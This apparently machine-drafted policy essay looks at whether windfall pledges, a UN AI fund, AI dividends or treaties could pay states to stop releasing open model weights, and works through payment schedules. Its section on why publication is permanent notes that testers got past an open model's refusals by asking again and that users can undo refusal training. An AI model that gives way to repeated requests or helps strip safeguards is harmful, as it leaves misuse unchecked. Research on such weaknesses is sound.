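# Windfall pledges and global AI funds as payment to states for giving up open release of AI models

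## Open model weights and the idea of paying states not to release them

Most of the strongest AI models run only on the developer's computers, and customers use them over the internet. Others are open-weight models, which the developer publishes as files for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers cannot recall these files once they are published, and people in the field disagree about whether they should keep publishing models that could, for instance, help an attacker break into a hospital's network.

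Developers in China, France and the United States all publish the weights of strong models, so a limit on open release would need the consent of several governments. Some of them would be giving up something they value, and one way to win their consent is to pay them. Several existing proposals would share the profits of advanced AI with the world through company pledges, a United Nations fund or regular payments to citizens. Nobody drafted these proposals as payment for holding back open models, but they are the nearest thing to a ready source of money for that purpose.

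### What weights are, and why publication is permanent

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training material well. The finished numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about one trillion weights, of which some 52 billion are active at each step, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Muse Spark Open, from the American company Meta, has 816 billion. It runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

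A customer of a closed model never holds its weights. The customer sends requests to the developer's servers and gets answers back, so the developer can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban accounts, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. The customer can therefore lose access in ways that would not affect a model on the customer's own machines. On 12 June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell nationalities apart in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), which cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

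Publishing a model's weights removes the customer's exposure to the developer, but also the developer's controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, screening and bans all require control over access, which the developer of a published model lacks. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without undoing the training, by asking again a few times. Copies are also shared between users and run on private systems that nobody can observe. Licences do little about this. Mistral's licence requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who wants to sell Large 4 as a service,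 which gives Mistral a legal claim against a business but no way to delete the file from anyone's disk.

Releasing a model's weights is also not enough to make it open source. None of the 16 notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction hardly matters for a limit on release, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

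Published model weights cannot be recalled, so payments could only buy restraint on future releases. If a state took ten yearly payments and let its developers publish in the eleventh year, the payers would have bought ten years of delay and could not reverse the release. This is a reason to pay in instalments, each conditional on continued restraint, rather than in a lump sum at signing.

### Who publishes, and how far behind the leaders they are

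Chinese firms publish most of the strongest open models. In late 2026 these firms include Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. Two weeks earlier, Meta had released Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which led the American open models in a comparison that the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka posted two days later.

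The newest dated estimate of the gap between open and closed models comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched each major open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier open flagships were behind by similar amounts when they were released: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures may understate the gap because, as Raschka points out, the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

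Other measurements of the lag are similar but vary with the task. A report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, put it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). On a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the best closed model. The gap was much wider on a test of scientific work, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most open models under 10%.

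Governments worry most about hacking ability, where open models are estimated to lag closed ones by a little longer than they do in general ability. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives six to seven months in October 2026. The same group's estimates for general ability were about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It is hard to see a steady trend in these numbers. With no agreement in place, a capability that first appears in a closed model seems to reach downloadable models two to seven months later, except perhaps in science. Paying states not to release weights is worthwhile only if it makes that delay longer.

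The reason to pay states not to release model weights is that open models can help attackers. Software makers often post a security fix in public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI treats the months between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses. There is also a serious argument for open release. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in the article calls this overstated, because a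 ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

### Why one releasing state is enough

Most international limits work in proportion to how many states keep them. If nine of ten equal polluters cut their emissions, most of the pollution stops. Open weights are different because a single copy can serve the whole world. Attackers anywhere can download the strongest model that developers in any state have published, so a limit on the capability of open models holds only if every state keeps to it. Economists call this kind of good a weakest-link good because the least cooperative party sets the level for everyone.

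Based on Raschka's December scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been the best downloadable model if every American developer had kept its weights private, so the open frontier would not have moved. If only developers in China, the leading country, had held back, the public could still have downloaded Ergo, and the open frontier would have slipped from 93 days behind to at most 177, an added delay of no more than twelve weeks.

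Many American developers depend on Chinese weights, contrary to the assumption behind the twelve weeks. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Chinese restraint would therefore reduce American releases too, though Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines have both trained large models of their own. Bans by the countries receiving the weights are a poor substitute for not releasing them. According to @IT, at least eight jurisdictions restricted hosted AI services, but companies kept running the weights on their own machines.

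Paying a state to prevent open release can make sense because the state may gain from publication while the world loses. Suppose publishing a model brings the developer's home state a benefit worth 10 and causes harm worth 50 worldwide, including 2 in that state. The state gains 8 overall and lets the developer publish, although the world as a whole loses 40. A payment above 8 would make the state better off blocking publication. The smallest payment a state would accept is its reservation price. Here the other countries would avoid harm worth 48, so they could pay that price several times over and still gain.

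The deal becomes less worthwhile for the payers as more states become able to publish. If one release does about as much harm as several, since one copy is enough, then paying three such states costs at least 24, while the remaining countries avoid harm worth 44. With five, the bill is at least 40 and the harm avoided is also 40, so the payers gain nothing. Each of the five can also ask for much more than 8, because its refusal would make the payments to the other four useless. Payment may also tempt a sixth state to build a strong model in order to collect. The payers' main advantage is that few states can publish frontier models today, and the leading publishers are concentrated in one of them.

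### The states that would lose, and the firms they would have to bind

Two groups of states would lose out if open release ended. Releasing states have firms or institutes that can publish powerful open weights and would have to stop. Relying states build on weights that others publish and would stop getting new ones.

A state that stopped releasing open models would lose mostly users, since the direct sales at stake are modest. Mozilla estimates that open models handle roughly a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. @IT reports that Chinese open models grew from under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to over 45% by April 2026. It also reports that the Chinese government wrote the spread of open source into its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 and its five-year plan of March 2026. A payment to Beijing would therefore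 have to outweigh the benefits of a national policy that is working.

A government can take the money, but the decision to publish usually belongs to a firm, such as Moonshot, Mistral or Meta, unless the government intervenes. Firms already choose case by case. Alibaba published a mid-sized Qwen model in August 2026 but in November offered its flagship Qwen4-Max only through its servers, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The June order to Anthropic shows that Washington can stop a company's service abruptly, but it has been less willing to do the same to open weights. Mozilla notes that it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined it, and the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves open ones out. In the European Union, developers of freely licensed models have lighter duties under the AI Act unless the model poses "systemic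 risk", which regulators presume when training used a very large amount of computing. These duties regulate publishing, whereas a paid promise of non-release would require a ban on it. The government would probably also have to pass on part of the payment, since the firm bears much of the loss. Switzerland is a rare case where the state is closer to the decision, because a public consortium trained the national model on public supercomputers and released it.

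States that rely on open models are far more numerous. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives the examples of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal, and a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Mozilla also counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads, which makes a closed model on a foreign server awkward or unlawful for the uses that matter most to a government. Relying states would keep every model already public, but they would lose later ones above the agreed limit and fall further behind each year.

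States that use open models but release none have a weak bargaining position, because they have no release to withhold. A payer who cares only about stopping publication has no reason to compensate them, and money paid to the releasing states does not make up for the user states' loss. Some countries belong to both groups. France has Mistral, yet the strongest open models available to Europeans are overwhelmingly Chinese, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The French government would therefore have two losses to value, one as a publisher's home and one as a customer.

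### The proposals, and three tests for them

Three proposals could supply the money. Under the Windfall Clause, an AI firm would make a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large. The Global Fund for AI, which the United Nations' advisory body on AI proposed in 2024, would pool voluntary contributions to build AI capacity in poorer countries. An AI dividend would be a regular payment to people or governments out of AI profits, taxes or publicly held shares.

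A finance ministry weighing such an offer would need to ask whether the promise is credible, whether it is funded, and whether the sum is large enough. Credibility matters because the state gives up each release on the day it holds the model back, while the money may come years later, from a company or government that by then has got what it wanted. The promise is funded if somebody has the money or a firm duty to pay it, rather than a plan to pay from profits that may never arrive. The sum is large enough if it exceeds the state's reservation price, the least it would accept, which includes whatever the government thinks it is worth to run, inspect and change the AI it depends on without another party's permission.

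## Check what the money is promised for

A finance ministry has to know what it would be promising in return before it can judge whether a promise of money is credible, funded or large enough. Some proposals for sharing the gains of AI amount to a gift, some to a tax, and a few to an exchange. A ministry can tell them apart by reading each one as a contract and asking who pays, who receives the money, what triggers a payment, what condition the recipient must meet to keep it, and what remedy each side has if the other defaults.

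A payment for non-release needs a recipient who can prevent release, an explicit condition on release, and a remedy for the payers if a model is released anyway. Suppose a fund sends a government $100 million a year, and a firm in that country openly releases a model above the agreed limit. If the agreement has no condition on release, the government has broken no promise and next year's payment is still due.

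### The three proposals as contracts

| | Windfall Clause | Global Fund for AI | AI dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | An AI firm that has signed | Governments and private donors, voluntarily | AI firms through taxes or profit shares, or a public fund that owns AI shares |
| Recipient | People or projects worldwide, through a trust or similar body | Poorer countries building AI capacity | Usually residents of a country, in some versions governments |
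| Trigger | Profits pass a very high threshold | Donors contribute and the fund approves a grant | Yearly profit, tax or share income arrives |
| Condition | None on release | None on release; grants go to AI capacity | None on release; residence is usually enough |
| Remedy | A claim against the firm, if the pledge is binding; none against a recipient | None against a donor who gives nothing | Whatever the law that created it provides |

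None of the three makes payment depend on holding back open release. The Windfall Clause binds only the firm, so recipients promise nothing, and they may not be governments. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions organisations that specialise in sending money directly to individuals. A household that receives a cash transfer has no say in whether Moonshot publishes its next Kimi model.

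The UN's fund restricts how a country may spend a grant and would need rules on which countries are eligible, but these rules would not limit what a country's developers may publish. Open release may even serve the fund's purpose, because open weights are among the cheapest ways to build AI capacity, and many of the projects the fund supported would probably use them.

An AI dividend usually goes to people because of where they live. GovAI's report discusses a version in which a public body or a group of governments would buy shares in firms along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. This would be the easiest of the three to turn into payment for restraint, since a public body would hold the assets and could stop a yearly payment. It would also give recipient governments a small stake in the profits of closed models, which free alternatives reduce. But the incentive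 would be weak, because a state entitled to 1% of the dividends would bear only 1% of the loss when one of its developers undercut the firms paying them.

Turning the other two into payments for giving up open release would take more than an extra clause. The Global Fund would have to pay China, France and the United States, although it exists to help poorer countries. Under a Windfall Clause with a release condition, a closed-model company would pay foreign governments to keep its free competitors off the market, and competition authorities might object even if the safety reasons were good.

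### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, the first author of the Windfall Clause, has also proposed sharing benefits as part of an exchange. His *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests a coalition built around the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop outsiders from undercutting these two commitments. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech, which combined the promotion of civilian nuclear technology with controls on its dangers.

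Benefit sharing in this scheme compensates states for the burden of regulation. The states that gain most from advanced AI would fund benefits for other members, especially those in the Global South. Each recipient could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash. States would qualify by joining, and members would have to enforce common safety standards at home. A state that failed to do so could be expelled and lose access to advanced AI chips and software.

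Restricting open release is not one of the three commitments, but it follows from them for models with dangerous capabilities. Members would protect the weights of those models against theft and keep non-members from acquiring them, and a government that let a firm post the weights publicly would be giving them to every non-member. Models without dangerous capabilities would stay outside the scheme, under each member's own law.

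The scheme is a weak way to limit open release because its penalty falls mainly on states that depend on American and allied chips. China, home to the leading publishers of open models, already faces export controls on chips and is trying to build its own supply chain, so expulsion would hurt it less than it would hurt France. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. A coalition without China could stop Mistral and Amazon from publishing their strongest models, but the public could still download Kimi and GLM.

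O'Keefe also warns against benefits that a state could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips or model weights. Payers would prefer benefits they can withdraw, but recipients would prefer to keep them. Access to a hosted model is easy to cut off, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026. Cash lies in between, because a government that broke the agreement would lose only the later instalments. Someone would still have to supply the money, and O'Keefe notes that arms control regimes have had persistent trouble with funding.

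### What a state could receive besides money

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own interests), and geopolitical aims such as cooperation on safety. Only the geopolitical motive gives a payer a reason to require that a state give up open release, and that condition can directly undermine self-determination.

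The same report lists three things that payers could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; and financial proceeds. It counts open models as a form of access. A non-release agreement would therefore replace one kind of benefit sharing with another, and the two might not be equally valuable. At early 2025 prices, moderate monthly use of a leading hosted model cost about $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per unit of use were falling quickly, and payers could subsidise the rest, but a subsidy would not let users inspect or keep the model.

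*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other governments in exchange for safety commitments, distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing gives others gains from AI while leaving the balance of power between giver and recipient about the same. Power sharing changes that balance, for example by giving the recipient advanced military technology or a right to help decide how the strongest models are used. The line is blurry because very large payments that nobody can revoke also shift power.

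The essay's test case is an American attempt to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Money alone might fail, because the United States could later break the agreement and keep a powerful technology, leaving China with little benefit from having stopped. If tensions were high, China might even attack American data centres to prevent that. Offering China real power over the technology might succeed where aid would not.

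Giving up open release is a much smaller concession than halting development. China could keep training the strongest models it can and let its own firms and agencies use them. It would give up foreign users, influence over what other countries build on, and the improvements that outside developers make to its models. These are serious losses, but money could plausibly compensate for many of them. A state that relies on other countries' open models is in a harder position, because spending a cash payment on hosted models would leave it more dependent than before.

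Some of the offers in the essay come closer to what such a state would lose. The United States could let other governments add tests for its strongest models, or give them a say in deployment decisions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes much further, proposing an international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The project would be modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, and one of its aims would be to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Governments are unlikely to build such an institution just to keep some model weights private, but if they built it for other reasons, a limit on open release could be part of the deal.

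The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to support other countries' access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for advanced computing of their own. A partner with a good medical or farming tool may care less about owning the underlying model. That might work for a government that values the service, but it offers little to one that wants protection against being cut off.

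### What draft treaties offer to states that join

Proposals for treaties to limit AI development rely little on cash to persuade states to sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found three inducements beyond safety itself: joint research, a share of AI resources and technology, and trade. Under one of the proposals, by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

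A much more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic done in training, and monitor runs above 10^22. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 and 5 times 10^24, so both are above the limit. Developers could not train new models at that scale, so they would have none to publish.

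In return, according to a companion post by MIRI, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Wealthier members would give lower-income ones technical assistance and share the costs. The post gives no figures for any of this. States outside the coalition would lose access to advanced chips and face import bans on their AI services. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its own large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence.

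*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also require members to pay yearly dues on a scale derived from the UN's. Help for members that want to build up their own capacity would depend on voluntary contributions, much as it would under the Global Fund.

These draft treaties rely mainly on what countries would lose by staying out. That threat would be strong if the United States and China both joined, because almost nobody else could then obtain enough chips to train a leading model. It would be much weaker if China stayed out. A government that wants only to limit open release, and has no chip coalition behind it, has more need to offer money than the drafters of these treaties do.

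### Whether the money should come with conditions

The first argument for unconditional sharing is need. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could erode the advantage many poorer countries now have in labour-intensive work. Those countries would suffer the disruption whether or not model weights were openly released. Governments could also reasonably object to losing aid over a release condition they had no part in drafting. A UN count covered seven major agreements on AI governance made outside the UN. The members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

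Conditions can also cause harm. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, many projects that transferred green technology to poorer countries had restrictive intellectual-property clauses that made the technology harder for recipients to adapt. GovAI's report raises the possibility that powerful states would impose new trade controls so they could later offer relief from them. A state that accepted such an offer would be making concessions to regain something it used to have. Open weights are an obvious target for these controls, since governments that rely on them can already download them for free.

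Defenders of conditions reply that unconditional money doesn't change a state's reasons for releasing AI models openly. They can also point to the weak record of unconditional giving, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A government may find it easier to defend a payment that protects its own hospitals from hackers.

The strongest answer to this is that money for restraint goes to states with the power to cause harm, so states that merely rely on open models would get little or nothing. The payments would also last only as long as the payers felt threatened. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows a similar risk. States without nuclear weapons accepted limits for security, and their lasting inequality with the nuclear powers has become more contentious. Supporters of conditions can cite the same treaty, which many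 people credit with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons.

Both cases are sound, but for different recipients. Money for a state that can publish strong models has to be conditional, because otherwise the payers get nothing in return. A condition on a state that cannot publish them achieves very little now, and it would be hard to defend withholding help from a poor country over a model it has no means of building. Such a state could still promise not to publish models above the limit in future. It would give up little today by promising, and it would no longer be tempted to build a strong model in order to be paid for not publishing it.

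### What a non-release condition would have to define

**The capability threshold.** Most proposals for limiting AI set a threshold in training compute, because officials can count chips and computing time. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A compute threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same computing, and two of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues cite would revise it as often as every couple of months. It works especially badly for open release, because a developer can take someone else's published weights and improve them with comparatively little further training.

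A condition based on tested capability would be closer to what the payers care about, but the tests are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in the wording of a test can change the result. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering biology questions is easier than helping a novice build a weapon. A condition could therefore allow developers to publish any model that fails the tests. It would also block some harmless models, and the payment would have to compensate for that loss. Testers would first need to remove the model's refusal training, because users can do the same.

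Negotiators could instead define the limit as a delay. A state might promise that its developers would publish nothing stronger than the best closed model of twelve months earlier. On Raschka's December scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so the rule would have held it back for about nine more months. The limit would rise as the technology improved, and each year's payment would give defenders a known amount of time. The main drawback is that a model can be a year behind in general ability but much closer in hacking, so the delay would have to apply separately to dangerous skills.

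**The covered actors.** A government's promise has to cover the firms, universities and public laboratories that publish models, as well as people who move. If researchers could leave a covered firm, set up abroad and release the next version from there, the payments would only change where the release came from. MIRI's draft addresses a similar problem with duties not to assist banned research, which would apply to a member's people and organisations wherever they went. A release condition would need similar duties for staff, foreign subsidiaries and developers who modify older open weights until they pass the limit. Governments would also have to bind themselves, and O'Keefe expects them to be less willing to regulate their own AI projects than private ones.

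Theft makes it hard to define a breach. If every leak counted, a government could lose its payment because of a foreign hacker, but if none did, a firm that wanted to publish its model could stage a theft. A workable rule would require specific security measures and treat a leak as a breach only when the state had failed to enforce them.

A breach by publication is much easier to detect than secret training. Under MIRI's draft agreement, catching a hidden training run would involve tracking chips, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers, whereas anyone online can see a model posted on a public website. The disputes would be over who trained it and whether it exceeds the limit. An anonymous upload could come from any of several countries, and the payers and the accused government would each have a reason to prefer their own tests. The payment agreement would need to name the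 tester in advance and specify which side has to prove its case when the result is close.

Because nobody can recall published weights, the payers would do better to require developers to submit a model for testing some weeks before release, and to treat failure to do so as a breach even if the model later proves harmless. The payers could also put part of the money in escrow, an account controlled by a neutral party, and forfeit it to the state if they default. If the payments stop, a state whose developers had agreed to withhold their models can let them publish the latest ones the same day. A state that only relied on other countries' releases could not do this, and would have to depend on the escrow account or on a treaty that it could enforce.

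## Calculate what the Windfall Clause would pay

The Windfall Clause includes a schedule that links payments to profits. Once a government knows what it would have to promise, its finance ministry can use the schedule to calculate the payment for any level of profit it assumes.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms sign the clause while extreme profits are still unlikely. It sets the threshold for a "windfall" at a yearly profit of about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. The proposal responds to the worry that a few firms could own systems that do most of the work, while the people those systems replace cannot retrain fast enough. The money would support people who lost their jobs, reduce inequality and make the transition less turbulent.

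A firm might sign to win goodwill, to recruit researchers who care about such pledges, or to make governments less likely to tax it heavily or seize it. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company in the Belgian Congo, is a loose precedent. It made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

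The contract is between the signatory, which is the AI firm, and the distributor, which receives the money and spends it or passes it on. A state would at best be a beneficiary, so the distributor would have to bring any claim against a firm that failed to pay.

O'Keefe and colleagues set six criteria for the payment schedule, which they call the windfall function. Anyone should be able to check what a signatory owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy at the time of payment, because a profit that is enormous today may be modest in a much richer world (scale-sensitivity). It should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems it addresses (adequacy). Signatories should owe small sums before they reach windfall profits, which gives both sides practice and makes it harder for a firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound (pre-windfall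 commitment). A firm that earns more should always keep more (incentive alignment). Signing should not leave a firm unable to compete with rivals that did not sign (competitiveness).

A state that wants compensation would like large payments early, but a firm that gave away much of its profit before it dominated its market could lose to rivals that kept theirs.

### The windfall function

The drafters offer the schedule below as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. It works like income tax brackets. In the last column, P is the firm's yearly profit before tax and G is GWP.

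| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit within the bracket | Bracket if GWP is $120 trillion | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% of (P − 0.1% of G) |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 0.009% of G + 20% of (P − 1% of G) |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion | 1.809% of G + 50% of (P − 10% of G) |

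A firm whose profit equals 2% of GWP would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1% (0.009% of GWP), and 20% on profit between 1% and 2% (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, or a little over 10% of the firm's profit. With GWP at $120 trillion, the firm would earn $2.4 trillion and pay about $251 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues set their other worked example in 2060 because a survey of AI researchers gave 2061 as the median year by which AI would outperform people at every task. They suppose that a firm earns a $5 trillion profit in a world economy of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total for the year is $488.12 billion, more than all charitable giving in the United States in 2018.

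Each rate applies only to profit within its own bracket, so the bill rises without sudden jumps. A firm earning exactly 1% of GWP, or $1.2 trillion, would owe $10.8 billion, plus 20 cents on the next dollar of profit. If crossing that line made the firm liable for 20% of all its profit, the bill would jump from $10.8 billion to $240 billion. A firm with profit between $1.2 trillion and roughly $1.49 trillion would then keep less than one just below the line, giving it an incentive to waste money to stay under it.

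The function applies to each firm separately, so the total depends heavily on how concentrated the profits are. If one signatory earned $6 trillion, it would owe about $971 billion. If ten signatories split that profit equally, they would owe only $48 billion in total. AI could therefore make the world much richer without producing much money under the Clause. This matters for states that publish open models, since free alternatives tend to spread profits across more companies. Ending open release would make a large payout more likely, but mainly by helping a few closed firms become far richer.

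### What the promise costs a firm and what it is worth to a state

Whether directors may sign the Clause depends on its likely cost. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have required corporate gifts to be reasonable, guided by the tax rule that limits deductible gifts to 10% of a company's taxable income. Payments under a triggered Clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the cost on the day of signing, when a windfall is unlikely and any payment is decades away.

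The estimate, made from the standpoint of 2019, assumes a 1% chance that the firm earns the $5 trillion by 2060 and then owes $488.12 billion every year forever. It multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year until the payment is due. The first payment, due in 41 years, is therefore worth about $6.5 billion in 2019, and all the payments together are worth $64.9 billion. Multiplying that total by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million.

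O'Keefe and colleagues say they discount at 10% a year, which means dividing by 1.1 for each year. They multiply by 0.9 instead, which is equivalent to a rate of 11.1%, and the difference becomes large over 41 years. With the usual factor of 1/1.1^t, the first payment has a present value of $9.8 billion, the whole series is worth $107.9 billion, and the expected cost is about $1.08 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that the Clause would cost 60% more than the 2015 gifts of Gilead Sciences, that year's largest corporate cash donor, which gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. The corrected cost is 2.6 times Gilead's gifts. That is still a small cost for a company that really has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year.

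A finance ministry can use the same method to value the promise. At a 10% discount rate, one firm's pledge is worth about $1.08 billion today across all recipients. If the distributor divided the money by population, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get a share worth about $180 million, which is very little in return for a lasting limit on what its firms may publish.

Governments often discount the future at lower rates than software companies do, which makes the same pledge worth much more to them. At 3% a year it is worth about $50 billion, of which China's share would be $8.5 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar point in reply to critics who doubt that the Clause can be both cheap for firms and valuable to the public. But nearly a third of the $50 billion comes from payments due in 2100 or later, and few governments would limit their own developers today in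 return for money from a company that may not exist by then.

The date payments start affects the expected cost even more than the discount rate does. If a firm in 2026 saw the same 1% chance of owing the same yearly sum from 2035, its expected cost at a 10% discount rate would be about $23 billion, more than 20 times the corrected estimate. A pledge that is worth more to states therefore costs the firm more. The drafters call the project time-sensitive because a firm that expects windfall profits is less likely to sign.

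The value also depends on how many firms sign. If ten firms each had a 1% chance of a windfall, each would bear an expected cost of $1.08 billion, and their pledges would be worth $10.8 billion in total to recipients. Recipients would still have about a 90% chance of receiving no windfall payment.

### What firms would owe on recent profits

The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. If world output is about $120 trillion, a firm owes nothing until its yearly profit passes $120 billion, and the 20% rate starts at $1.2 trillion.

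According to the Windfall Clause paper, only one company in the world had 2018 profits high enough to reach the 1% bracket. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned $111 billion, about 0.13% of that year's GWP, and would have owed roughly $250 million if it had signed. Apple came second with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. Both figures are profits after tax, although the Clause counts profit before tax. Apple's pre-tax profit was about $73 billion, still too low to owe anything.

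The largest technology companies have since crossed the first threshold. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, earned roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, earned roughly $140 billion in its financial year to January 2026, and Microsoft earned a little over $120 billion in its year to June 2025. If they signed the clause, Alphabet would owe about $400 million, Nvidia about $200 million and Microsoft a few tens of millions. Together they would pay less than $700 million a year, or about eight cents for each person in the world. If all three doubled their profits and the world economy stayed the same size, they would owe about $5 billion.

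These sums overstate what the Clause would pay on AI profits alone, because the function counts a firm's whole consolidated profit, including Alphabet's income from search advertising and Microsoft's from office software.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much further from owing anything. Both spent more than they earned in 2025, so they would have had no profit to share. Even a laboratory with sales of $100 billion a year and no costs would owe nothing. With a profit margin of 20%, which O'Keefe and colleagues call unusually high, a firm would need sales of more than $600 billion before it had to pay. To reach the 20% bracket, it would need $6 trillion, roughly 15 times Alphabet's sales in 2025.

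The table shows how little the Clause pays over most of its range, with GWP held at $120 trillion.

| Yearly profit | Owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $160 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.25% |
| $300 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

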